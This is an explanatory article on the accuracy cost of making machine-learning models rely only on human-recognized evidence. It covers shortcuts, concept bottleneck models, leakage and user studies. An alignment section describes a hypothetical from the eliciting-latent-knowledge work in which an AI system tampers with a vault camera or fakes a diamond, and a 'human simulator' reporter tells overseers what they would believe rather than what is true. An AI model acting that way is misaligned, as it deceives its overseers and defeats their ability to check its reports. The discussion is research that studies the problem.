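# The cost of restricting AI models to evidence that people recognize

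## The two arguments and how the price is measured

A machine-learning model takes an input, such as a photograph, a medical scan or a row of a spreadsheet, and returns a prediction. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions match the known answers for a large set of examples, and the model can learn any pattern that improves the match. A model that grades arthritis from knee X-rays may come to rely on bone spurs, as a radiologist would. It may also rely on a faint texture that no radiologist has described, or on traces left by a particular scanner.

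People who act on such predictions often want the model to use only the bone spurs. Features like these, which people can perceive, name and accept as relevant to the question, are *recognized evidence*. A *legibility constraint* is any rule or training method that makes a model depend only on recognized evidence, or makes its reasoning checkable by people. A model under this constraint is compared with an *unconstrained model*, which has the same task and training data but may use any pattern in the input. Researchers disagree about how the constraint affects accuracy, largely because it excludes both accidental patterns that would have misled the model later and real signals that people have not noticed.

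### Recognized evidence, unrecognized features and shortcuts

*Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts* (Wang, Jabbour and colleagues, 2022) divides the information in an input into three parts. C is the recognized evidence. U is the *unrecognized valid features*, which predict the outcome reliably, even in new settings, but which people have not noticed or named. S is the *shortcuts*, features that predict the outcome in the training data through an accidental link that can break elsewhere. In the knee example, C contains bone spurs and the other textbook signs, U would be whatever else in the image reflects the state of the joint, and S is the type of scanner. If a hospital tends to use its mobile scanner for patients who have trouble walking, images from that scanner will show severe disease more often. A model can then score well by detecting the scanner, but the link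 is gone at a clinic with different equipment.

According to the shortcut argument, a model should use only C, because then it cannot use S. Most other remedies require developers to know the shortcut, so that they can balance it out of the data or penalize it during training, but restricting a model to C also works against shortcuts that nobody has suspected. The restriction also adds information, because people know things about the task that the training data do not contain. Beth Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* describes a dog-breed dataset in which every husky stands on snow. A rule about large, fluffy, wolf-like dogs and a rule about white pixels at the bottom of the picture fit these data equally well, and nothing in particular would make a neural network learn the first rule rather than the second. A person who has never learned the breeds would still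 reject the rule about pixels, because they know that the name of a breed refers to an animal.

The lost-signal argument starts from the fact that C records only what people have noticed so far. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) explains the loss using the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. The theorem implies that concepts a model computes from an input carry at most as much information about the outcome as the input does, and less if they miss relevant information in the input. More data cannot fix this, because the missing information never reaches the part of the model that makes the prediction.

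The amount of U is an empirical question, and it will vary by task. Wang and colleagues point to acute respiratory failure, where clinicians identify the cause correctly only about 70% of the time. Models have done better and have worked across hospitals, which would be unlikely if they relied on a shortcut specific to one site. One model recognized flare-ups of chronic obstructive lung disease using a "saber sheath" trachea, a windpipe narrowed from side to side. Most clinicians, if asked which features a model should use, would mention over-inflated lungs but not the narrowed windpipe, even though medicine already had a name for it. The boundary between C and U therefore depends on who lists the features as well as on what the field knows.

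### Why accuracy in training cannot separate U from S

Training data alone can't show developers which features are valid and which are shortcuts. If it could, they could keep U, drop S and ignore legibility. The usual check on a model is its accuracy on held-out data, which are examples from the same source that were not used in training. This check can't separate U from S, because they differ only in how well they predict outside that source. Suppose a certain texture accompanies the disease in a hospital's scans. The disease might cause the texture, or the hospital's equipment might. Both cases can produce exactly the same training and held-out sets, so any procedure that uses only those data must return the same model in both.

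*Shortcuts* (Jacobsen, Geirhos and Michaelis, The Gradient, 2020) demonstrates this with a small network that sorts pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right, so either shape or location was enough to tell them apart. The network correctly classified new pictures that followed the same pattern, but tests with the positions changed showed that it had learned location and ignored shape.

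*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways a model can come to rely on a shortcut. Sometimes the most accurate model for the training data has to use it. The paper's example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. A doctor's decision to draw the mark may rest on information that the photograph does not show, so a model that ignores the ink scores lower on held-out data. In other cases, many models reach the same held-out accuracy, some with the shortcut and some without it, and the training procedure picks among them arbitrarily. The paper calls this *underspecification* and reports it in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health-record prediction. Changing the random seed, the number that sets a model's starting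 point, could alter the model's behaviour on new kinds of data while its held-out accuracy stayed the same. In these cases a better model with the same held-out accuracy exists, and the difficulty is getting the training procedure to return it.

If S adds nothing once C is known, as Wang and colleagues assume, then anything that improves accuracy beyond C must be a real signal and so belong to U. But nobody can test that assumption without first knowing S, and the ink marks violate it.

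### Ways to impose the constraint

The oldest method is a fixed feature list. Designers decide which quantities matter, and the model computes its prediction from those alone. The model is easy to inspect, but it can't use anything outside the list. For images, a *concept bottleneck model* does something similar. It first predicts a list of human-named concepts, then predicts the answer from that list alone. Because the concept scores come from a neural network, they may pick up *leakage*, which is information about the answer that isn't evidence for the named concept. For example, if a score labelled "bone spur" also varied with the scanner, the model could still use the scanner as a shortcut.

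Developers can also mask the regions of an image where people see no relevant evidence. The model can still use any pattern in the remaining pixels, including shortcuts and valid features that people don't recognize. For language models that write out their reasoning, the corresponding method is to reward only steps that a person or a program can check, which can also reduce accuracy.

All of these can take a milder form. A *soft constraint* favours recognized evidence but lets the model use other features when they add accuracy. In one design from Wang and colleagues, a first model predicts the outcome from C, and a second model uses the whole input to predict the first model's errors. This recovers U, and it is safe as long as S is uncorrelated with the part of the outcome that C leaves unexplained. If S and U are correlated, the second model can learn the shortcut again.

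### The price of legibility

The *price of legibility* is the error of the constrained model minus the error of the unconstrained model on specified test data, so a negative price means the constrained model is more accurate. The error may be the share of wrong answers or the mean squared error, so the sizes of prices from different tasks are seldom comparable.

Medical studies mostly report AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With ten sick and ten healthy patients there are a hundred pairs, and a model that scores the sick patient higher in 85 of them has an AUC of 0.85. AUC can be calculated without choosing the score at which to raise an alarm. The price in AUC is the unconstrained model's value minus the constrained model's.

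The words "stated test data" matter because the price can change under *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. Examples include a new hospital, a new scanner, and a change in which patients doctors refer. The same pair of models can have a positive price on held-out data from the old hospital and a negative price on data from the new one.

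Kriuk (2026), in *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap*, measured how much the performance lost to a constraint varies when only the test changes. The model predicted wildfire severity from four weather variables and the fire's coordinates, and the constraint forced predicted severity to move in one fixed direction as each weather variable increased. Performance was scored by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare and common classes equal weight. When Kriuk held out map squares one degree wide, the constraint lowered the score by 0.0456. With squares ten degrees wide, it appeared to raise the score by 0.0139. That gain is smaller than 0.0220, which Kriuk estimates is the smallest difference the experiment can detect, so the safer reading is that the loss became too small to detect.

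The price also depended on which other variables the model could use. Under random splits, it was 0.0473 with coordinates available and 0.3470 without them, because the model had been using location as a proxy for weather. Kriuk also proves an upper limit on the price. The best constrained model can never do worse than the best model without the weather variables, because a model that ignores them trivially satisfies the constraint. A small price may therefore mean only that the model hardly needed the constrained variables.

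### A worked example

Wang and colleagues use a small linear problem that illustrates both arguments, and the price can be calculated from it in a few more lines. Let the outcome be Y = C + U. All variables have mean 0, C and S have variance 1, and U is independent of both. In the training data S always equals C.

An unconstrained linear model can then predict Y perfectly with (1 − t)C + tS + U for any number t, since the first two terms always add up to C. Because the data do not determine t, a standard tie-breaker is to choose the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights (the "minimum-norm" fit). That sum is (1 − t)² + t² + 1, which is smallest at t = 1/2, so the fitted model is C/2 + S/2 + U, which uses the shortcut S for half of what C should supply.

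In use, the correlation between C and S falls to r. The model now misses by (C − S)/2. The variance of C − S is 2 − 2r, so the mean squared error is a quarter of that, (1 − r)/2. The model that sees only C predicts C, misses U every time, and has an error of Var(U) in training and in use alike. The price of legibility is therefore

Var(U) − (1 − r)/2,

and the constraint pays only if Var(U) is below (1 − r)/2.

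| Correlation in use | Error of free model | Constraint pays if | Price if Var(U) = 0.25 | Price if Var(U) = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1 | 0 | never | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| r = 0 | 0.5 | Var(U) < 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| r = −1 | 1 | Var(U) < 1 | −0.75 | −0.25 |

At r = 1, nothing has changed since training, and the constraint discards the unnoticed signal U without any benefit. At r = 0, the shortcut has become noise, and whether the constraint helps depends on whether U has more or less than half the variance of the recognized signal. At r = −1, the link has reversed, as it might if a second hospital kept its mobile scanner for healthy athletes, and the constraint helps even when U is fairly strong.

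The free model's error in use depends on the tie-breaker. For a general t, the error is 2t²(1 − r), so a training procedure that landed on t = 0 would give a model with no error at any r, and one that landed on t = 1 would give four times the error in the table. All of these models would perform perfectly on held-out data from the old source, which makes this a simple case of underspecification. The example also favors the C-only model by assuming that C and U are uncorrelated. If they were correlated, the model's weight on C would absorb part of U's effect, and no amount of training data would correct the weight.

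### When a restriction costs accuracy without any shift

Restricting a model can reduce its error even when the unrestricted model does not rely on a shortcut. In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) treat interpretability as a restriction, without settling what "interpretable" means. Someone marks some of the models that a training procedure might return as acceptable, and training must choose one of those. They split the chosen model's error into two parts. *Approximation error* is the error of the best model in the permitted set. *Estimation error* is the extra error that results when training picks a worse model than that one because its sample is finite.

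Shrinking the set of permitted models can never lower the approximation error, and may raise it by removing the best model. It can lower the estimation error, because a smaller set offers fewer ways to fit the training examples by chance. The usual bound on estimation error grows with the square root of d/m, where m is the number of training examples and d is the VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the permitted models can label in every possible way.

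The effect of the restriction on accuracy therefore depends largely on the amount of data. When examples far outnumber d for the full set, estimation error is negligible with or without the restriction, so the restriction increases total error only by the rise in approximation error, which may be zero. With moderate data, the restriction may reduce estimation error by more than it raises approximation error. Suppose the best free model errs on 5% of cases and the best legible one on 7%. If training on a small sample adds 6 points of error to the free model and 2 to the legible one, the legible model is more accurate, with 9% error against 11%, though it loses this advantage once the sample is large. The smaller set may also lose its advantage if the full set contains a nearly perfect model, because the full set's estimation error can then shrink much faster, in proportion to d/m.

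*The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) contains an example of each kind. Its training penalty pushes a neural network towards an additive form, in which each input contributes separately and a person can read each contribution. On the California Housing data, every step towards additivity reduced accuracy. On smaller datasets, an additive model could beat the unconstrained network, clearly on wine and marginally on concrete.

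Dziugaite and colleagues also argue that requiring legibility can make learning computationally harder. Some short logical formulas are easy to read but, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, infeasible to find from examples in the worst case. Rewriting such a formula as a much longer one over new variables makes the search feasible but the result hard to read. A major limitation here is that their theory assumes training and test examples come from the same distribution. It explains when legibility helps against overfitting but does not cover shortcuts.

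### Rudin's case that the trade-off is often absent

Many writers take the trade-off for granted. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) describes interpretable models as fundamentally less expressive, meaning that they can represent a narrower range of functions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that the trade-off must exist. Rudin's claim is strongest for structured data (tables with meaningful columns), where simple and complex methods often perform about equally well once the data has been carefully prepared.

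Rudin's main example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Because the team could read the models, they found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose. Correcting these improved accuracy far more than changing the algorithm would have. A study that compares models once on a fixed dataset will miss this benefit.

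Another example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It draws on more than 130 factors, but on data from Broward County, Florida, a three-rule model using only age, sex and number of past offences had similar error rates. This is a strong argument against secrecy but a weaker one about unrecognized features because, as Rudin notes, experts designed COMPAS by hand, without a learning algorithm to search for hidden patterns. Rudin argues that if black boxes do find such patterns, an interpretable model might find them too, provided they matter enough to improve predictions. In the terms used here, people can move a feature from U to C once they know to look for it. It remains an open question whether they can do so in time and for every kind of feature. Rudin also proposes that, for some high-stakes decisions, nobody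 should deploy a black box where an interpretable model performs equally well.

Later evidence on tables is less favourable than Rudin's experience suggested. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against the trade-off. However, its own study compares 16 interpretable methods only with one another, on 216 datasets, and the "tax" it finds is in training time. *TabArena* (2025), a public benchmark, includes unconstrained models as well. Its interpretable entry, the explainable boosting machine, adds up a readable curve for each column. With tuning and ensembling, it had an Elo rating, which is computed from head-to-head results, of 1292, against 1569 for the leading neural network. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of that size means losing about five comparisons in six. The boosting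 machine fell short of the best method on each dataset by an average of 14.4%, compared with 6.4% for the leader. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the top ten were all either large pretrained networks for tables or heavily optimized systems that automate model building.

These figures show a real loss of performance on ordinary held-out data. They do not show what happens after a shift, and a fixed benchmark cannot measure the repairs that Rudin's team made by reading their models. The boosting machine also uses the same named columns as its rivals, so it gives up only hard-to-read combinations of recognized features.

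### Why alignment researchers care

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, including systems more capable than the people overseeing them. In alignment, the lost-signal problem concerns *inaccessible information*, which consists of facts that a model represents internally but that people cannot check themselves or obtain just by training the model on answers they can check. For example, a model that predicts what someone will say next may represent what that person is thinking, yet people may have no reliable way to get that information from the model.

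In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that operates a vault's machinery to protect a diamond. The system chooses among plans by predicting what a camera will show. Some plans are too complicated for a person to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. People could restrict the system to plans they understand, but Christiano and colleagues worry that incomprehensible plans may prove very effective, which would give someone a strong incentive to build systems that use them. On this view, the loss of effectiveness from the restriction bears directly on safety, because a large loss makes it less likely that everyone will accept the restriction.

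Their alternative is to let the system use everything and train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, and two kinds of reporter fit those answers equally well, even if the human labels contain no mistakes. A *direct translator* turns the prediction model's own picture of events into words. A *human simulator* reports what a person watching the video would believe. The two give different answers when a plan makes the camera show something false. The problem is the same as with the stars and moons, except that here nobody can assemble a test set to reveal which reporter the system has learned, because it would consist of cases that people cannot judge.

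The husky example comes from another of Christiano's proposals, which Barnes explains. One searches for written instructions that people find plausible and that predict the labels well, instead of training a network directly on the labels. People then apply those instructions to new cases. This would keep the human judgement that rejects snow as evidence of a husky, while letting people use patterns from far more data than they could study. Barnes concedes that features people can put into words may not compete with pattern recognition that can't be put into words. She also concedes that it is much less clear how written instructions could help a person with protein folding, for example, than with identifying dogs.

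## Bird photographs: predicting only through named concepts

Bird identification is a favourable test for models that may use only named features, because birdwatchers can put much of what they look for into words, such as the colour of a wing or the shape of a beak. Most of the research relies on one dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Annotators marked the visual attributes in each photograph, so researchers can train a model on the attributes as well as the species.

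### From photograph to concepts to species

Programs that identified animals through named attributes existed by 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, rebuilt the idea with modern networks. In their bird model, an image network takes a photograph and returns 112 scores, one for each yes-or-no concept, such as whether the wings are black. A label predictor then uses only those scores to choose a species. It is a single linear layer with a weight for each concept-species pair, and it picks the species with the highest weighted sum.

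Koh and colleagues trained the two parts in three ways. In *independent* training, the label predictor learns from the human concept labels, so it receives the image network's imperfect scores only when the model is in use. *Sequential* training finishes the image network first and then trains the label predictor on its scores, so the label predictor can adjust to typical mistakes. *Joint* training adjusts both parts together to minimize the species error plus λ times the concept error. A very large λ amounts to sequential training. As λ approaches zero, the concept labels stop affecting training and the model becomes unconstrained. For the birds, they set λ to 0.01.

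| Model | Error on original photographs | Price | Error with changed backgrounds | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.240 | 0.065 | 0.482 | −0.145 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.243 | 0.068 | 0.496 | −0.131 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.199 | 0.024 | 0.482 | −0.145 |
| Unconstrained model | 0.175 | | 0.627 | |

On the original photographs, the two stricter bottlenecks were between 6 and 7 percentage points less accurate than the unconstrained model, although the same design lost no accuracy on knee X-rays. The comparison slightly favors the bottlenecks, because they learned from the concept labels and the unconstrained model did not. Koh and colleagues also trained a network that predicted the concepts as a side task but could use anything in the image to choose the species. Its error was 0.162, the lowest of all. Compared with that network, the gaps in error for the three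 bottlenecks widen to 0.078, 0.081 and 0.037.

For the last two columns, Koh and colleagues cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new scene. In training, every species had its own type of scene, so robins might always appear against the sky. For the test, they shuffled the pairings. The unconstrained model then misclassified 62.7% of the birds, and the bottlenecks misclassified between 48% and 50%. This is probably because several species share each concept. Birds with black wings appeared in front of many kinds of scene in training, so the scene predicted wing colour poorly even though it predicted species perfectly.

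Koh and colleagues caution that they would not expect just any list of concepts to give this protection, which also depends on the kind of shift. The protection was only partial here too. The image network made about twice as many concept errors on the pasted pictures as on the original photographs. It may still have relied partly on the scenes, or the pasted pictures may simply be harder.

### Planted noise and two soft constraints

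The case for a strict bottleneck weakens if a milder restriction protects against shortcuts equally well and has fewer drawbacks. Wang and colleagues tested this on the same birds with a different shortcut, the amount of random noise in the image. They reasoned that photographs of birds that are hard to observe in the wild may be noisier. They tied the noise level to a bird's concepts, and through them to its species, in the training data and one test set. A second test set had no added noise.

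| Model | What it can use | Accuracy with the shortcut | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Whole image | 75.7% | 55.8% |
| Bottleneck | Concept scores | 71.6% | 72.8% |
| Concepts plus image, no penalty | Both | 76.0% | 69.7% |
| Residual fitting | Both | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| EYE penalty | Both | 76.0% | 75.2% |

The bottleneck scored 4.1 points lower than the unconstrained model while the shortcut held and 17.0 points higher once it was gone. Both soft constraints did better than the bottleneck on each test set. They matched the unconstrained model when the shortcut was present and lost almost nothing when it disappeared. Giving a model the concept scores alongside the image was not enough to prevent a larger drop, since the version without a penalty lost about six points.

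Residual fitting is the two-stage design from the previous section, which can let the shortcut back in if it is correlated with unrecognized valid features. The second method is meant to avoid this weakness. It trains everything at once and adds a penalty, called EYE, on the model's weights. Let θc be the weights on the concept scores and θx the weights on features that a network extracts from the whole image. The penalty is

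‖θx‖₁ + √(‖θx‖₁² + ‖θc‖₂²),

where ‖θx‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and ‖θc‖₂² is the sum of the squared weights. Because θx appears twice, relying on the free features costs more. A single weight of 1 costs 1 if it sits on a concept and 2 if it sits on a free feature. When a shortcut merely duplicates a concept, the cheapest solution puts all the weight on the concept. The ordinary minimum-norm fit in the earlier example split that weight evenly between C and S. An unrecognized valid feature keeps its weight under the EYE penalty, because dropping it would raise the prediction error. Wang and colleagues used the strongest penalty that did not make validation accuracy statistically worse than the unconstrained model's.

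Both methods assume that the shortcut does not affect the concepts themselves, just as a change of scanner does not create a bone spur. They also assume that the shortcut adds nothing to the prediction once the model has the concepts. Wang and colleagues tested what happens when each assumption is broken. To break the first, they trained the concept predictor on images in which noise was linked to species. The model with soft constraints outperformed the other models until that link reached full strength. To break the second, they replaced more and more of the concept scores with random numbers, which made the shortcut relatively more informative. The model with soft constraints again outperformed the others until no real concepts were left, when it performed about as well as the unconstrained model.

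Wang and colleagues got less reassuring results on a medical task, detecting fluid in the lungs from chest X-rays. The shortcut was the patient's sex, which added information beyond the concepts. Every method lost much of its performance when the researchers reversed the link between sex and disease, though the EYE model still did better than the alternatives. The "concepts" were 2,048 internal features of a network trained to detect enlarged hearts, a related task that the researchers chose using medical knowledge. Nobody had named these features, so the result is more about robustness than legibility.

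### Whether the concepts explain the accuracy

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) gives strong reasons to doubt that a score labelled "black wings" is evidence about wings. The first is how the photographs were labelled. A single online worker annotated each photograph, and the results were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow receives that label, even one whose wings are out of view. Each species therefore has one fixed pattern of 112 labels. A network that recognizes the species from any cue can output that pattern and achieve perfect concept accuracy without using the wings.

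The voted labels match the original annotations for only about 82% of photograph-concept pairs. Some mismatches are annotators' mistakes, but agreement rises only to about 84% when counting just the annotations that workers marked as certain. A network that predicted only what is visible in each photograph should therefore match the voted labels a little over 80% of the time. Koh and colleagues' bottlenecks matched them about 97% of the time, which suggests that they often predicted what is typical of a species instead of what was visible.

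Saralajew and colleagues then estimated how well the concepts alone predict the species. They gave classifiers the original human annotations for each photograph, without the image. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds, compared with 0.5% for guessing and more than 70% for widely used bottleneck models. If 37.5% were the highest accuracy possible using only evidence that people recognize, a model restricted to that evidence would score at least 45 or so percentage points lower on these birds than the unconstrained model of Koh and colleagues.

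A model can legitimately exceed this figure, because annotation mistakes lower it and yes-or-no labels discard detail that an image network can use, such as how curved a beak is. Saralajew and colleagues treat roughly 37% as the middle of a reference band. A bottleneck far above it may be using finer evidence for the named concepts, or its scores may contain leakage.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines two forms of leakage using mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. In *task leakage*, a concept score reveals more about the species than the true concept label does. In *inter-concept leakage*, it reveals more about another concept than the true label does. As an example of task leakage, a model might score "black wings" at 0.91 for crows and 0.97 for ravens. Both scores indicate black wings, but the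 label predictor can use the difference to separate the species.

Rounding the scores to yes or no would remove that difference, but it does not solve the problem on CUB, because the voted labels encode the species even when every score is 0 or 1. In the audit by Saralajew and colleagues, rounding a standard bottleneck's scores lowered the achievable species accuracy only from 69.0% to 68.5%.

Saralajew and colleagues trained image networks to predict only the concepts, then froze them to find where the extra information enters. They tested how well a simple linear classifier could recover the species from the concept scores. Its accuracy was 72% when the network could use the whole bird, but 43% when each score could depend only on a patch of 33 by 33 pixels, which is close to what the human annotations support. Patches of 17 and 9 pixels gave 32% and 16%.

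Some of this loss occurred because the smaller patches removed legitimate evidence, since a tiny patch cannot show a shape or a pattern. Concept accuracy also fell, from 95.8% with the whole bird to 90.4% with the 33-pixel patches and 76.2% with the smallest. Changing the network may also have changed more than the patch size. The effect of joint training is easier to interpret. With 33-pixel patches, adding the species objective raised recovery from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%, so the scores identified species better while measuring their named concepts less accurately.

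Even the small patches were often in the wrong place. With the voted labels, the strongest response for a head concept fell near the head 80% of the time, but for a body concept it fell near the body only 18% of the time. The networks often used the head to score wings, bodies and tails, because the head is a good guide to species. Training on the original per-photograph labels raised the body figure to 46%, though the figures for tails and legs remained below 10%.

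Saralajew and colleagues also tested a *concept embedding model*, which gives each concept a score and a list of unnamed numbers. Blurring the relevant body part lowered the scores of that part's concepts by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, about twice the effect of blurring a random area. Yet it changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. Someone reading the concept scores would have had little indication of why the prediction changed.

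Given these findings, the bottlenecks in the earlier experiments may have blocked the shortcuts without relying only on the evidence that their concepts name. A bird's head stays the same when the background changes, so a "wing" score computed from the head can resist a background shortcut. In the noise experiment, Wang and colleagues trained the concept predictor on images whose noise had no link to species, which would protect the model whether or not its scores measured the right body parts.

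### The case for allowing some leakage

Researchers disagree about whether to remove leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, treat it as a defect, provide a score for each of its two forms, and recommend ways to design models that leak less. A user who reads a leaky model's concept scores can no longer reconstruct how the model reached its answer.

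Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a leak-free model is practical only if the concept list is complete, meaning that the image reveals almost nothing more about the answer once the concepts are known. Real lists are rarely complete. A model identifying reptiles from a list without "scales" will fail unless the missing information enters some other way. On CUB, shortening the concept list reduced accuracy most for designs that limit task leakage, such as independent training. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if the model remains accurate and still responds properly when a person corrects its concepts. He proposes training models to predict well when they receive the correct value of every concept.

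This is a good argument against judging a model by its leakage alone, and Saralajew and colleagues accept it, provided that developers find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts. It answers the shortcut argument less well. Espinosa Zarlenga considers the worry about shortcuts legitimate but sets it aside because shortcuts affect neural networks in general. For someone who adopted a bottleneck to block unknown shortcuts, letting in valid features that the concepts miss is a problem if shortcuts can get in the same way.

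Some designs, called *side-channel models*, explicitly give the label predictor unnamed information from the image along with the concept scores. The soft constraints of Wang and colleagues are one example, with rules that discourage use of the channel. Debot and Marra (2025) explain in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* that such models can often match the accuracy of unconstrained ones whatever the concept list, because in the extreme case they can ignore the concepts.

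Debot and Marra measure this dependence by replacing the side channel's content with something unrelated to the image and counting how often the prediction stays the same. On a dataset of celebrity faces and another of handwritten digits to add up, models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the channel, some of them even when the concepts were sufficient for the task. Penalizing changed predictions reduced this reliance, sometimes with little loss of accuracy. One linear model for classifying faces as young or not scored 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it.

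The side channel can also make up for a label predictor that is too simple. If the answer is yes when exactly one of two concepts is present, no weighted sum of the two can express the rule, so a linear model has to compute the combination in its side channel. Restricting this model to the named concepts lowers its accuracy, even though people recognize all the relevant evidence.

A developer could instead look for the missing concept and add it to the list. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) examines how the known concepts relate to each other for signs that one is missing. In its example, an observer describes positions on Earth by the distance to each pole and expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. A traveller who descends below the surface gets closer to both poles, which the observer can't explain without adding depth as a concept. The method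 compares the named concepts with features that a network has found unaided and flags contradictions of this kind. It can show that a list is incomplete, but people still have to work out what the missing concept is.

### Recent models that come close to unconstrained accuracy

Several recent papers report little or no loss of accuracy, but their concepts are more loosely defined than the annotated bird attributes. In a common approach, a language model writes phrases that describe each class, and a vision-language model scores how well each phrase fits a photograph. These serve as the concept scores, so no person has to annotate the photographs.

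*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading the resulting accuracy can be. In many of these models, one linear step turns image features into concept scores and another turns those scores into a label. Two linear steps are equivalent to one, so training can recover an ordinary classifier whatever the concepts are called. On a set of everyday images in 100 classes, such models exceeded 85% accuracy both when their concepts were random strings of letters and when they were terms from Roman law.

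Tapli and colleagues add a non-linear step between the image features and the concept scores, so that the two stages can no longer be merged into one. With this change, using meaningless concepts lowers accuracy by about 25 points, to roughly 60% on 100 classes, so a good deal of information still passes through scores with meaningless names.

Tapli and colleagues also train the label predictor to imitate an unconstrained classifier, to recover accuracy with relevant concepts. This raised accuracy from 82.27% to 85.47%, compared with 91.30% for the unconstrained classifier. With the strongest image encoder, the gap was only 0.42 percentage points (96.14% against 96.56%). Their best result on CUB was 86.73%, using an encoder already fine-tuned on those birds. They acknowledge that the models still need testing for leakage, so the small gap may not show how much accuracy is lost when the concepts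 are used as their names suggest.

*ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) goes further by finding the concepts automatically. The candidates come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The method selects the features that best reproduce the predictions of an unconstrained "teacher" model, and an automated system then names them. Across six image datasets, not including CUB, the method used an average of 145 concepts and scored 0.4 points below the teacher.

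Here people receive a short list of features that the machine already uses and can check what each one means, rather than limiting the evidence in advance. This could lead them to recognize a valid feature they had not recognized before, but selecting the features does not protect against shortcuts. Stammer and colleagues note that if the teacher relies on a shortcut, the bottleneck will reproduce it, though they expect a short list to make the shortcut easier for a person to spot.

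### Whether named concepts help people decide

A slightly less accurate model could still be the better choice if people make better decisions with it. In a bottleneck, a user who sees that the model failed to detect a striped chest can correct that concept and get a new prediction. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections on the birds, assuming that people never misjudge a concept, and found that accuracy rose substantially, most of all with independent training. But if the chest score really depends on the head, as the audit suggests, correcting it after looking at the chest may not have the intended effect.

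*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea in two experiments with 705 people in total. In one, 342 participants classified photographs of two similar sparrow species with help from a model that used six concepts. The researchers chose photographs that clearly showed all six features and checked the labels by hand, which avoids many of the problems with CUB's annotations. Each person saw ten photographs, and the model classified eight of them correctly.

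Participants without help were right 73% of the time. Those who saw only the model's answer reached 79%, those who also saw its concepts 82%, and those who could change the concepts 83%. Both groups with concepts did significantly better than people working alone, but neither did significantly better than the group that saw only the answer. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. The rest were right 86% of the time, significantly more often than people who saw only the answer, although those who chose to change concepts may have been more motivated. All the groups with help used the same bottleneck, so the experiment did not test whether a more accurate unconstrained model would have helped them more.

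In the other experiment, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and the concepts were vaguer, such as time pressure. Accuracy was 76% without help, 81% with only the model's answer and 83% with the concepts as well, whether or not people could change them. The three groups with help did not differ significantly overall. But when the model's answer was wrong, people who could see the concepts but not change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer.

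Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts are most useful when the task is hard for the user, the concepts are easy to recognize, and people interact with them. In both experiments, participants who changed concepts were less inclined than those who saw only the answer to agree that the model could outperform a novice.

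## Image patterns that people cannot see

A concept bottleneck can use only features that someone has named, whereas part of an ordinary image classifier's accuracy may come from patterns that nobody would name because nobody can see them. The main evidence comes from *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered very slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. In an example from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, a network labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence, after a change to the pixels too small for people to notice. To find such a change, an attacker typically calculates how the model's error depends on each pixel, then adjusts each pixel's value slightly in the direction that raises the error.

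Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the small pixel changes that fool image classifiers often carry real predictive patterns. Many researchers had blamed flaws in the model, such as overfitting to noise in the training data. Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so it learns any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. A tiny change can then replace one animal's faint patterns with another's without visibly changing the animal. If they are right, forcing a model to ignore these patterns should lower its accuracy.

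### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues give their definitions for two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 across the data.

- A feature is *useful* if it correlates with the label, so that the average of y·f(x) is at least some ρ above 0.
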